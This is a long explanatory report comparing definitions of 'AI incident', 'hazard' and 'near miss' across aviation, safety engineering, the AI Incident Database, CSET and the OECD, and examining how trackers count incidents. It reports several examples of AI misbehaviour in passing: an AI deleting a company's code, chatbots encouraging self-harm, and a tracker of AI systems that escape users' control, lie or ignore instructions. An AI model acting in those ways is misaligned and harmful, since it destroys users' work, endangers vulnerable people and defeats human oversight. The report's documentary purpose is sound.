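# What counts as an "AI incident": definitions of AI harms and hazards for incident reporting

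## What incident reporting is for, and the vocabulary it borrowed

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives recent examples: AI helped fraudsters carry out a $25.6 million scam, accidentally deleted all of one company's code, and produced explicit fake images of a celebrity. Public databases record such events, and laws in the European Union and California require some AI companies to report the most serious ones.

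Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what the term "AI incident" covers. Some authors include events that nearly caused harm, others exclude them, and one definition includes events where AI brought a benefit. The choice of definition determines what goes into a database, what the totals mean and what a company must report to a regulator. Most of the competing terms come from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, which never agreed on what they mean either.

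### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting across nine safety-critical industries in the United States and distinguished two purposes, learning and accountability. Systems built for learning collect reports of failures so that engineers and operators can change a product or procedure before the same thing happens again. They also provide early warning, since a run of minor reports can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. When the purpose is accountability, an authority uses the reports to order corrections, impose penalties and deter carelessness.

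Few systems manage both, because a pilot or a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. American aviation splits the work between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, while NASA, which has no power over them, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use them in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but it is hard to copy. NASA also runs a version for railroads, which only 23 of some 800 companies joined.

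Accountability systems usually require companies to report, and usually cover severe outcomes such as deaths and serious injuries. They can also be effective. Kesari (2023, cited by Wei and Heim) found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

The purpose of reporting therefore affects what people should report. An authority that wants to punish needs harm that has already happened and someone responsible for it. An engineer who wants to learn can also use events that did little or no harm, which are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody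 knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions, but if they do, most of the evidence will come from events that hurt no one.

Mandatory reporting may also reduce that evidence. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops on this at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Participants thought that mandatory rules could discourage companies from volunteering what they know, and that reports of near misses would fall the most.

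### Harm, hazard and near miss

Safety engineers start with the concept of harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, limits harm to injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", such as a toxic chemical in a tank. For AI, Perset and colleagues give the example of poor training data, which may later produce a biased system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss if the worst conditions in the system's surroundings also occur.

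Wei and Heim arrange these ideas in a sequence. A model with a dangerous capability is a hazard. When a company releases that model to the public, it creates a hazardous situation. If a user then makes a political deepfake with it and social media platforms remove the fake before it spreads, that is a near miss. If a model writes a cyberweapon and attackers use it, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim call near misses and harm events "incidents", and hazards and hazardous situations "issues". The distinction affects who can report what, because testers can find an issue before anything has gone wrong, while an incident comes to light only after the system is in use.

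A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The International Labour Organization's example is a brick that falls from scaffolding and hits nobody. Definitions differ on whether an event still counts when a safety measure prevented the harm. The OECD's AI workshops excluded such cases and counted only those where circumstance had averted the harm. The OECD's own glossary for chemical accidents includes both chance and "a planned control measure". If a chatbot's filter blocks a request for a weapon recipe, that would be a near miss under the glossary's definition but not under the workshops'. A filter that blocks ten thousand such requests a day would therefore produce that many near misses a day under the glossary's definition.

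### Accident and incident, in the air and in AI

Aviation has the most exact vocabulary. It comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international rules for investigating crashes, which the UN agency ICAO maintains. In the text that Wei and Heim reprint, an accident is an occurrence in the operation of an aircraft in which "a person is fatally or seriously injured", the aircraft suffers serious structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. For a crewed flight, the definition covers the time from when anyone boards intending to fly until everyone has left. It excludes injuries from natural causes and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other.

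In aviation, an incident is less serious than an accident. *Reportable Incidents*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, defines it as an occurrence, "other than an accident", in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". Between the two is the serious incident, where an accident nearly occurred. It differs from an accident "only in the result". The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if it burns them while they do so.

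Other fields define "incident" differently. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, uses "incident" for both harmful and harmless events, and calls the harmful ones accidents and the harmless ones near misses. The nuclear industry grades events from one to seven, and calls those at levels one to three incidents and those at level four or above accidents.

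In 2024, the OECD adopted another set of terms for AI, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential harms "AI hazards". A harmless cockpit fire is an incident in aviation, but the OECD would call its AI equivalent a hazard. The meaning of "serious incident" differs even more, since in aviation it is a narrowly avoided disaster and in the EU AI Act it is grave harm that has already occurred.

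| | Dangerous condition, no event yet | Event without harm | Event with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (ICAO Annex 13) | neither term applies | incident, or serious incident if an accident nearly occurred | accident if the harm is grave, otherwise incident |
| Electrical safety (IEC) | hazard | near miss | accident |
| AI, OECD | AI hazard | AI hazard, if harm was plausible | AI incident |
| AI, Wei and Heim | hazard or situation | near miss (a type of incident) | harm event (a type of incident) |

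The OECD's experts at first separated near misses from hazards. An early draft classed a self-driving car on sale with a known defect as a hazard, and the same car running through a junction without hitting anyone as a near miss. They later merged the categories because, as Perset and colleagues explain, they saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close enough to harm. That is a reasonable concern, but the two cases now share a label even though the second provides much more evidence about how the defect behaves.

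### The dispute over "AI accident"

Earlier writers tended to write about AI accidents or failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues broadly described an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Arnold and Toner also used the term in *AI Accidents* (2021), a brief for policymakers from the Washington think tank CSET. They warned that machine learning is fragile, that even the most advanced tools can fail unpredictably, and that the consequences will worsen as such tools spread to cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons.

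The opposite of an "accident" in this sense is misuse, where a person deliberately uses the technology for bad ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories leave out a great deal because both focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures around a technology. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash simply a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief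 executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objected to describing AI catastrophes as "accidents". He argued that the word suggests nobody could have predicted the harm, when the risk may have been obvious and "not taken seriously enough". He also argued that it excuses developers and hides the incentives that push them towards less caution. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he added in the discussion that followed. He was writing about catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, but his point also applies to smaller harms.

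The best reply came from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in the comments. He wrote that when a product fails, "accident" tends to invite blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them. To him, "structural" sounds much more like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes made a similar point about Three Mile Island, where the official commission on the "accident" assigned plenty of blame. Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point, but said "accident" still leads people to think that developers simply need to be more careful.

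Shah and Byrnes are right about engineering usage. Aviation investigators routinely find the causes of accidents without implying whether anyone was at fault. The definitions that the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka publishes in *Aircraft accident and incidents* state that identifying causes "does not imply the assignment of fault". Krueger has support outside engineering. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recommends "incident" because "accident" suggests to many people a random event that no one could have prevented.

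"Incident" also suits a reporting system because it leaves intent open, which is a stronger reason to prefer the word than the matter of blame. The International Atomic Energy Agency notes that an incident, unlike an accident, can be deliberate, and Perset and colleagues make the same case for AI, where malicious deepfakes belong in the record alongside malfunctions. The person filing the first report often cannot tell whether the event was deliberate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria for deciding which events need international attention, partly because people can rarely establish it at that stage. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. "Incident" can also cover harm from a system that works as its makers intended.

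The word "incident" doesn't indicate a remedy. A malicious user calls for limits on access, a brittle vision system for better engineering, and a disabled brake for a change in the pressures on the engineers. A count of incidents combines all three. Investigators can record the cause separately, but only after they have investigated.

### Five questions for a definition

Anyone defining an AI incident has to decide what kind of event counts, how it must be linked to an AI system, which harms qualify, whether the harm must have happened, and how severe it must be. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real cases, and several of them show how much each answer affects what counts as an incident.

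Requiring an incident to be an "event" excludes problems that have no clear starting point and no single occurrence to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. It is also hard to decide what counts as a link to AI. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because the AI was a possible means of detection and had not caused the attack. A looser test of "involvement" might have included it.

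The old list of harms to health, property and the environment fits some AI cases badly. Users of the chatbot Grok made non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, yet the harm did not reach "severe" in any category of the scale that Gomez and colleagues used, which had no good place for distress or loss of dignity. The choice between actual and potential harm also affects how cases are classified. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had an exposed database that gave researchers 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. This caused little actual harm, but the potential harm was not low. Severity also has to be expressed in either words or numbers. Perset and colleagues warn that words risk being vague, while numbers can be arbitrary and hard to compare between countries.

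If the definition of an incident is too broad, it can produce more reports than people can read. Wei and Heim caution that low thresholds can fill a system with reports of doubtful use, particularly if many are essentially product complaints. At a ratio of 300 near misses to every harmful event, a regulator that required reports of everything would need a very large staff or would leave reports unread.

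If the definition of an incident is too narrow, warnings go unreported, and companies will exploit the gaps. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and firms then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this gap. Waiting for proof of harm is even riskier when the only party aware of the danger has no way to observe the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but be unable to learn what that person did next. Public health authorities require early reports in such cases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

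## How the AI Incident Database, CSET and the OECD define an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), the think tank CSET and the OECD wrote their definitions of an incident for different purposes. AIID's editors needed a rule for sorting news stories and other public reports. CSET's researchers wanted to extract comparable facts about harm from such reports, and the OECD wanted wording that its member governments could share.

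In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a machine-learning tool that recommends drug doses, and for one kind of patient it recommends ten times the correct amount. In one version, a patient receives the overdose and falls seriously ill. In another, a nurse notices the error and withholds the drug. In a third, an audit finds the flaw before the hospital starts using the tool. The three organisations classify these outcomes differently, even though the defect is the same, and the version with the nurse is the hardest to classify.

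### The definitions in brief

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as an AI incident if it involves "alleged harm or near harm" and an AI system "is implicated". The harm can be to people, property or the environment. Allegations are enough because the database's editors don't investigate events themselves. They work from news articles, court filings and company statements, and need only one source that supports the essential facts. If the facts are disputed, they put a word such as "reportedly" in the incident's title.

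A stricter standard would exclude much of what the database exists to collect. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that public reports often lack key facts, and that sometimes nobody has those facts because the logs were inadequate or destroyed. Even a good investigation may not settle whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Without a stricter standard, however, an entry may rest on an untested claim, and editors sometimes have to revise or remove a record when later reporting undermines it.

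*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's AI Harm Framework, which has four required elements: an entity, a harm that it suffered or could suffer, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Users decide what counts as AI, which entities qualify and which harms to record, so the framework is a template for writing definitions. If one organisation included simple rule-based software and another tracked only generative models, their totals would differ even though both used the framework. Each is supposed to document its choices, so an outsider can work out why the totals differ.

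CSET wrote its own version for AIID's records. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which lists the questions, two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. The annotators could answer "maybe" to questions such as whether the incident involved AI. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

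*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm in any of four categories. The definition of an AI hazard is almost identical, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

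### What counts as one event

AIID's editors must be able to identify what happened, to whom and in what setting. Until 2022, the database had no place for reports that failed this test. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the resulting backlog, which included at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known misidentification. They could have treated the system itself as a violation of privacy, but human operators at the checkpoints might have imposed the same harms without it.

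Their solution was a second tier called an "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A lower tier might also encourage companies to disclose problems, since they could argue about the classification later. In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that small alterations to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. Such a vulnerability remains an issue until someone exploits it. They added that the choice between the tiers usually depends on whether anyone alleges that the stricter criteria for an incident apply.

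The same paper introduced "variants" for repeated cases of the same failure. If the checkpoint system misidentified a hundred people for the same reason, editors could record one incident and file the other 99 under it as variants, so they wouldn't have to research each one separately. The current guide keeps variants but lets editors create separate incidents when merging cases would hide differences in actors, places or consequences.

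Some harms have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. AIID has a single entry for it.

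Harm to society is even harder to classify. AIID recorded an incident in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the result, although no individual viewer had clearly been harmed. Under the 2026 guide, a study that finds a pattern without identifying particular cases is an issue, so a similar report might now be classified that way.

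To deal with this problem, CSET's version for AIID requires a physical or financial harm to have a specific victim whom someone could in principle identify. For harms such as discrimination, a recognisable group is enough. Hoffmann and Frase's example is people whose names suggest they are Black and were more likely to bring up Google advertisements for criminal-record checks. The OECD's wording is looser than either, since a "circumstance" can qualify and a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one.

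### The link to the AI system

AIID uses a but-for test, in which editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. The AI does not have to malfunction or be the main cause, so a scam that uses a cloned voice qualifies. AIID excludes a case where a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, because the AI did not cause the leak.

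CSET's "direct link" works in much the same way. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the fatal Uber crash of 2018, because the car's model had trouble recognising a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's emergency brake had also been disabled, but the AI need not be the only cause.

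A literal but-for test gives the wrong answer when an AI system fails to notice something. If a fraud detector misses a theft, the theft would still have happened without the detector. AIID avoids this by counting omissions and failed detections. CSET's test also covers cases where the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently.

The OECD's "directly or indirectly" covers all of these and more. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) classifies malfunctions, contributing factors and failures to act as direct links. Indirect links include human error, malicious use and overreliance, and the paper's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool. So if a doctor approves the tenfold overdose, the link is indirect but the event is still an AI incident. AIID and CSET would also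 count it as an incident if the patient would not have received that dose without the tool.

The OECD definition also covers the development of AI, so an incident can occur before anyone uses the system. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright. AIID's guide, however, warns editors against treating an event as an AI incident merely because someone collected data for training. If a developer copied a novelist's books to train a model, that might be an AI incident under the OECD definition, but AIID might reject the report.

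CSET's version for AIID also limits what counts as AI, excluding statistical formulas and rule-based software. Hoffmann and Frase apply this to a kidney-function equation that doctors used for decades. The equation underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. AIID has an entry for it, but under CSET's definition it was not an AI harm. If the hospital's dosing tool were a fixed formula, CSET would exclude the overdose too, however ill the patient became.

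### Which harms count, and how severe they must be

AIID accepts many kinds of harm, including injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to reputation and interference with civil liberties. The harm must go beyond "ordinary friction". A court filing that lawyers later corrected can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people normally doesn't qualify unless it has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

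Whether an event counts as a harm or only an inconvenience depends on who is judging it. In October 2020 a Scottish football club used an AI camera to broadcast a match, and the camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase observe that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. AIID lists it as an incident, although it seems unlikely to meet the current definition.

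CSET tries to limit such disagreements by separating tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is harm that an outsider can observe and verify, such as an injury (even scraped skin), a financial loss or damaged property. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, discrimination and violations of privacy, and CSET's annotators disagreed about it more often. In the version for AIID, they recorded three kinds: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They also gave up trying to separate intangible harm that had occurred from harm that might occur, because the line was unclear and the reports seldom had enough detail.

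The OECD's four categories are:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda interpret the OECD's harm categories broadly, putting psychological harm under health, disinformation under rights and financial loss under property. The OECD's list is therefore less narrow than it looks next to AIID's.

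Unlike AIID and CSET, the OECD defines levels of severity. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave harm in another category. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope". A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to either.

Governments decide for themselves what "serious" means, and the category they put a harm in can matter as much as the threshold they set. Some countries treat elections as critical infrastructure, while others would class damage to an election as harm to communities. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident, whereas harm to communities need only be serious. If deepfakes disrupted a vote and officials later reran it successfully, the event might therefore be a serious incident only in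 countries that class it as harm to communities.

### Harm that has not happened

AIID counts near harm as an incident only when something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, editors would usually not record near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. This rule also excludes the thousands of requests that a chatbot's filter blocks every day.

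CSET's version for AIID defines a near miss as a case where only "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention" prevented tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. This is a near miss if a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, but only a "harm issue" (their broader term for harm that could reasonably happen) if the junction is empty.

Two years later, CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) instead adopted the OECD's definition of an incident, but separated near misses from hazards. Its example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. The 2023 framework classed a very similar case as a less urgent issue. Dixon and Frase want mandatory reporting for near misses but suggest voluntary reporting for hazards, because they worry that too many reports about risks would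 overwhelm the system.

The OECD's "hazard" covers near misses and also weaknesses in a system's design or training at any stage of its life. The OECD attaches no probability to "plausibly", so even a flaw that exists only in a prototype can be an AI hazard. Paeth and colleagues planned to align AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the current guide still uses "issue". Renaming "issues" would not make the two categories match, because AIID counts near harm as an incident.

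### The overdose under each scheme

The table assumes that the tool meets each scheme's definition of AI. "Open" marks the cases where the texts support more than one answer.

| | Patient falls seriously ill | Nurse catches the error | Audit finds the flaw before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | incident | Open: incident (near harm) if the nurse's check is external to the system, otherwise probably an issue | issue |
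| CSET framework, version for AIID | tangible harm event | Open: near miss if the catch was atypical, otherwise a harm issue | harm issue |
| CSET reporting proposal, 2025 | incident | near miss | hazard |
| OECD | incident. Open: whether it is "serious" depends on the government | hazard, or serious hazard if the dose could plausibly have killed | hazard. Open: whether it still counts once someone has fixed it |

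The nurse's case is hard to classify under AIID's guide, which defines an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows. If the hospital requires a nurse to check every dose, that check could be a built-in safeguard, and the event would not be near harm. But the guide also says that a bank employee who stops a scam victim from transferring money has prevented harm by acting from outside the system, and a nurse who refuses to give a drug is doing something similar.

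CSET's word "atypical" may exclude a careful nurse's catch from near misses, because nurses routinely check doses, but would include a careless nurse's lucky catch. A hospital with good checks would then record fewer near misses than one with bad checks, even if the tool made the same mistakes in both. Dixon and Frase avoid this by including any harm that someone intercepted. Their rule is better for learning about the tool, because an error that a nurse catches is as much evidence of the defect as one that causes an overdose.

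The definitions also change how many incidents are counted. If all three versions happened at different hospitals, the OECD would count one incident and two hazards, while AIID could count two incidents and one issue.

### What a report should contain

Dixon and Frase also proposed a list of what companies should have to report, including the type of event, the type of harm, the technical and human factors behind it, the people affected and the response. For severity, they would record details such as how long the harm lasted, how many people it reached and whether anyone could put it right, but they left designing a rating scale to later work. They would also require technical documents about the system, its model and its training data, because databases that rely on news reports rarely have such details. Since some facts emerge only later, they recommended an independent agency to investigate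 significant incidents, like the one that investigates American transport accidents.

The OECD's common reporting framework requires less information. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from AIID and the OECD's AI incident monitor, product-recall portal and AI classification system, then reduced them to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's relationship to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional.

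Leaving the software's name optional makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a patient may not know which software chose the dose. It is too lenient for a hospital, which could omit the name of the dosing tool, the first thing other hospitals using it would need to know. The OECD says the framework is non-binding, and governments that adopt it can make more fields compulsory.

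## How trackers count incidents, and what the totals show

Before an event adds to a tracker's total, someone or some software must find it and decide that the tracker doesn't already list it. People do both for AIID. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software for both, and it lists about six times as many incidents.

### From news report to database entry

The early collection of the AI Incident Database (AIID) came mostly from web searches. A research assistant started with links that others had gathered, searched Google for similar cases and read the promising results on the first three pages. AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the press to cover.

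Today anyone can submit a source to AIID, usually a news article. An editor checks it against the database's definition of an incident, then searches for an existing record of the event. If there is one, the editor adds the source to it as another report. Under the rules Atherton and McGregor set out, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response doesn't create a second incident either.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received. Most contributors submit articles about incidents when they happen to read them, rather than searching systematically.

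AIM starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's definitions.
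3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, AIM lists it as a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary, compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge it with one of them.

AIM adds articles to an event for four days. An article that appears later is likely to become a separate event, unless the model in the last step matches it to the earlier one. The OECD's page gives AIM's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

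### Why AIM's total is larger

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the trackers, AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The gap in incidents could come from differences in the trackers' definitions, their sources or how they group reports.

The OECD's looser wording should raise AIM's count of incidents, but AIID's count includes some near misses that the OECD would call hazards. Event Registry also uses a very broad concept of AI when it tags the news. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, that concept includes anything that people once thought required human intelligence. The net effect of these differences on the totals is unknown.

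AIM almost certainly finds real incidents that AIID's contributors never see, because its software scans the world's news in several languages. But poor grouping adds entries without adding incidents, and a search by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that it adds many. They looked for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries and AIID had 12, roughly the same ratio as in the overall totals. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, AIM's 77 entries came down to three individual cases, while AIID's 12 included six.

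That topic is probably extreme, because a death linked to a chatbot can produce months of lawsuits and commentary. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms, AIM had seven matching entries over two years and AIID had three. If most topics resembled the chatbot cases, duplicates could explain the whole sixfold gap. If few did, most of the gap would be incidents that AIID missed. The totals alone don't show which is true, so someone would have to apply both definitions to the same articles and then match the entries by hand.

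### Trackers that count other things

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. Its definition of an incident, reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers a sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm", so a controversy about a system can appear beside an injury. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) puts the repository's size at more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more reports. This is close to AIID's total, but AIAAIC's figure includes issues as well as incidents, and some of the systems are simple algorithms.

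AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues vulnerabilities and failure modes. Each entry describes a flaw, which might cause many incidents or none, so adding AVID's entries to AIID's would not give a meaningful total. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that none of these four projects systematically records the information needed to identify why systems fail. For an AI agent, that information could include the reasoning it wrote out before it acted, which companies rarely publish.

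The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the severity of AIID's entries in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. It adds no incidents of its own. Ten of the categories come from CSET's framework, and the tracker's builders added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model's scores match a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' scores match each other. One incident can count in several categories, so adding the category totals together can count it more than once. The scores miss harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

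Newer, narrower trackers include the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Many of these reports might not count as incidents in other trackers, since a system can ignore an instruction without harming anyone.

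### Whether AI is becoming more harmful

The newest yearly figure is 362 incidents for 2025, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses AIID's data. That is up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. AIM's monthly count also rose, peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026. Several other things changed over the same period, so these increases don't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous.

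The most obvious reason incident counts could rise is that more people are using AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures that put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. A product with six times as many users could cause more incidents even if each use had become much safer. We can't tell from AIID or AIM whether this happened, because neither has a denominator, such as the number of conversations or automated decisions.

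Media attention grew as well, and both trackers depend on it. The OECD calls AIM a "media discourse monitor" and notes that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This is weak evidence of improvement, because more coverage of AI companies' stock prices would lower that proportion even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

AIID's totals also depend on how much work its editors can do. They added just over sixty incidents in June and July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*. They also add old cases. In September 2026 they created an entry for a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, which the press had covered in 2022. Because of such additions, the figures for past years keep changing and the latest year is probably the least complete, so reported incidents could be growing faster than the published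 figures suggest.

Changes in criteria are a bigger problem for AIM than for AIID. In November 2024 the OECD replaced an older machine-learning method with language models, and has been reclassifying earlier entries since. Until it finishes, comparisons across that date mix two methods. AIID's criteria have shifted less abruptly, and Stanford HAI prefers AIID's data partly because the records are stable.

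A survey in the same Stanford report avoids some of these problems because it asked organisations directly. The share that had experienced an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, perhaps only because they were using more AI.

The trackers also miss most incidents. Gary Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Even clear harm can go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the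 model.

The yearly totals therefore don't show that AI is becoming more harmful per use. The individual reports are still useful for finding new kinds of harm, because a single case is enough to prove that a harm can happen. In 2026 AIID added the case of an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taking tool had falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Other clinics with such tools can act on this report without knowing how often such errors occur.

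The mix of incidents has also changed. MIT found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Journalists may find deepfakes more interesting than software errors, which could skew these shares. But a general rise in coverage would increase the total and would not by itself change the mix.

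### When an incident begins, ends and repeats

Sidhu and colleagues list three unsolved problems in counting: when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. Trackers must choose a rule for each, and these rules affect the totals.

AIID dates an incident by the event itself or, if that is unclear, by when the harm first occurred. This works for a car crash but less well when someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, since the harm may have begun in one year and ended in the next. Because of its four-day limit, AIM could count a death in February and a lawsuit over it in August as two incidents.

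AIID's editors often give repeated failures separate entries instead of filing them as variants. The Kansas lieutenant has his own entry, and so does a California officer who used the same company's system to track a woman he was seeing. Separate entries make the pattern visible, but each additional officer caught raises the total. The 2026 guide also allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for the individual incidents within it. This helps people search the database, but a simple count may include the same harm twice.

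The number of people or events covered by an entry varies even more. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate this number for each AIID entry. They found six entries on wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors in both 2022 and 2024, but the 2022 entries covered six arrests and the 2024 entries covered between 15 and 71. For deepfake investment scams, 21 entries from 2025 covered between 23 and 970,166 victims.

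### Specifying the incident before counting it

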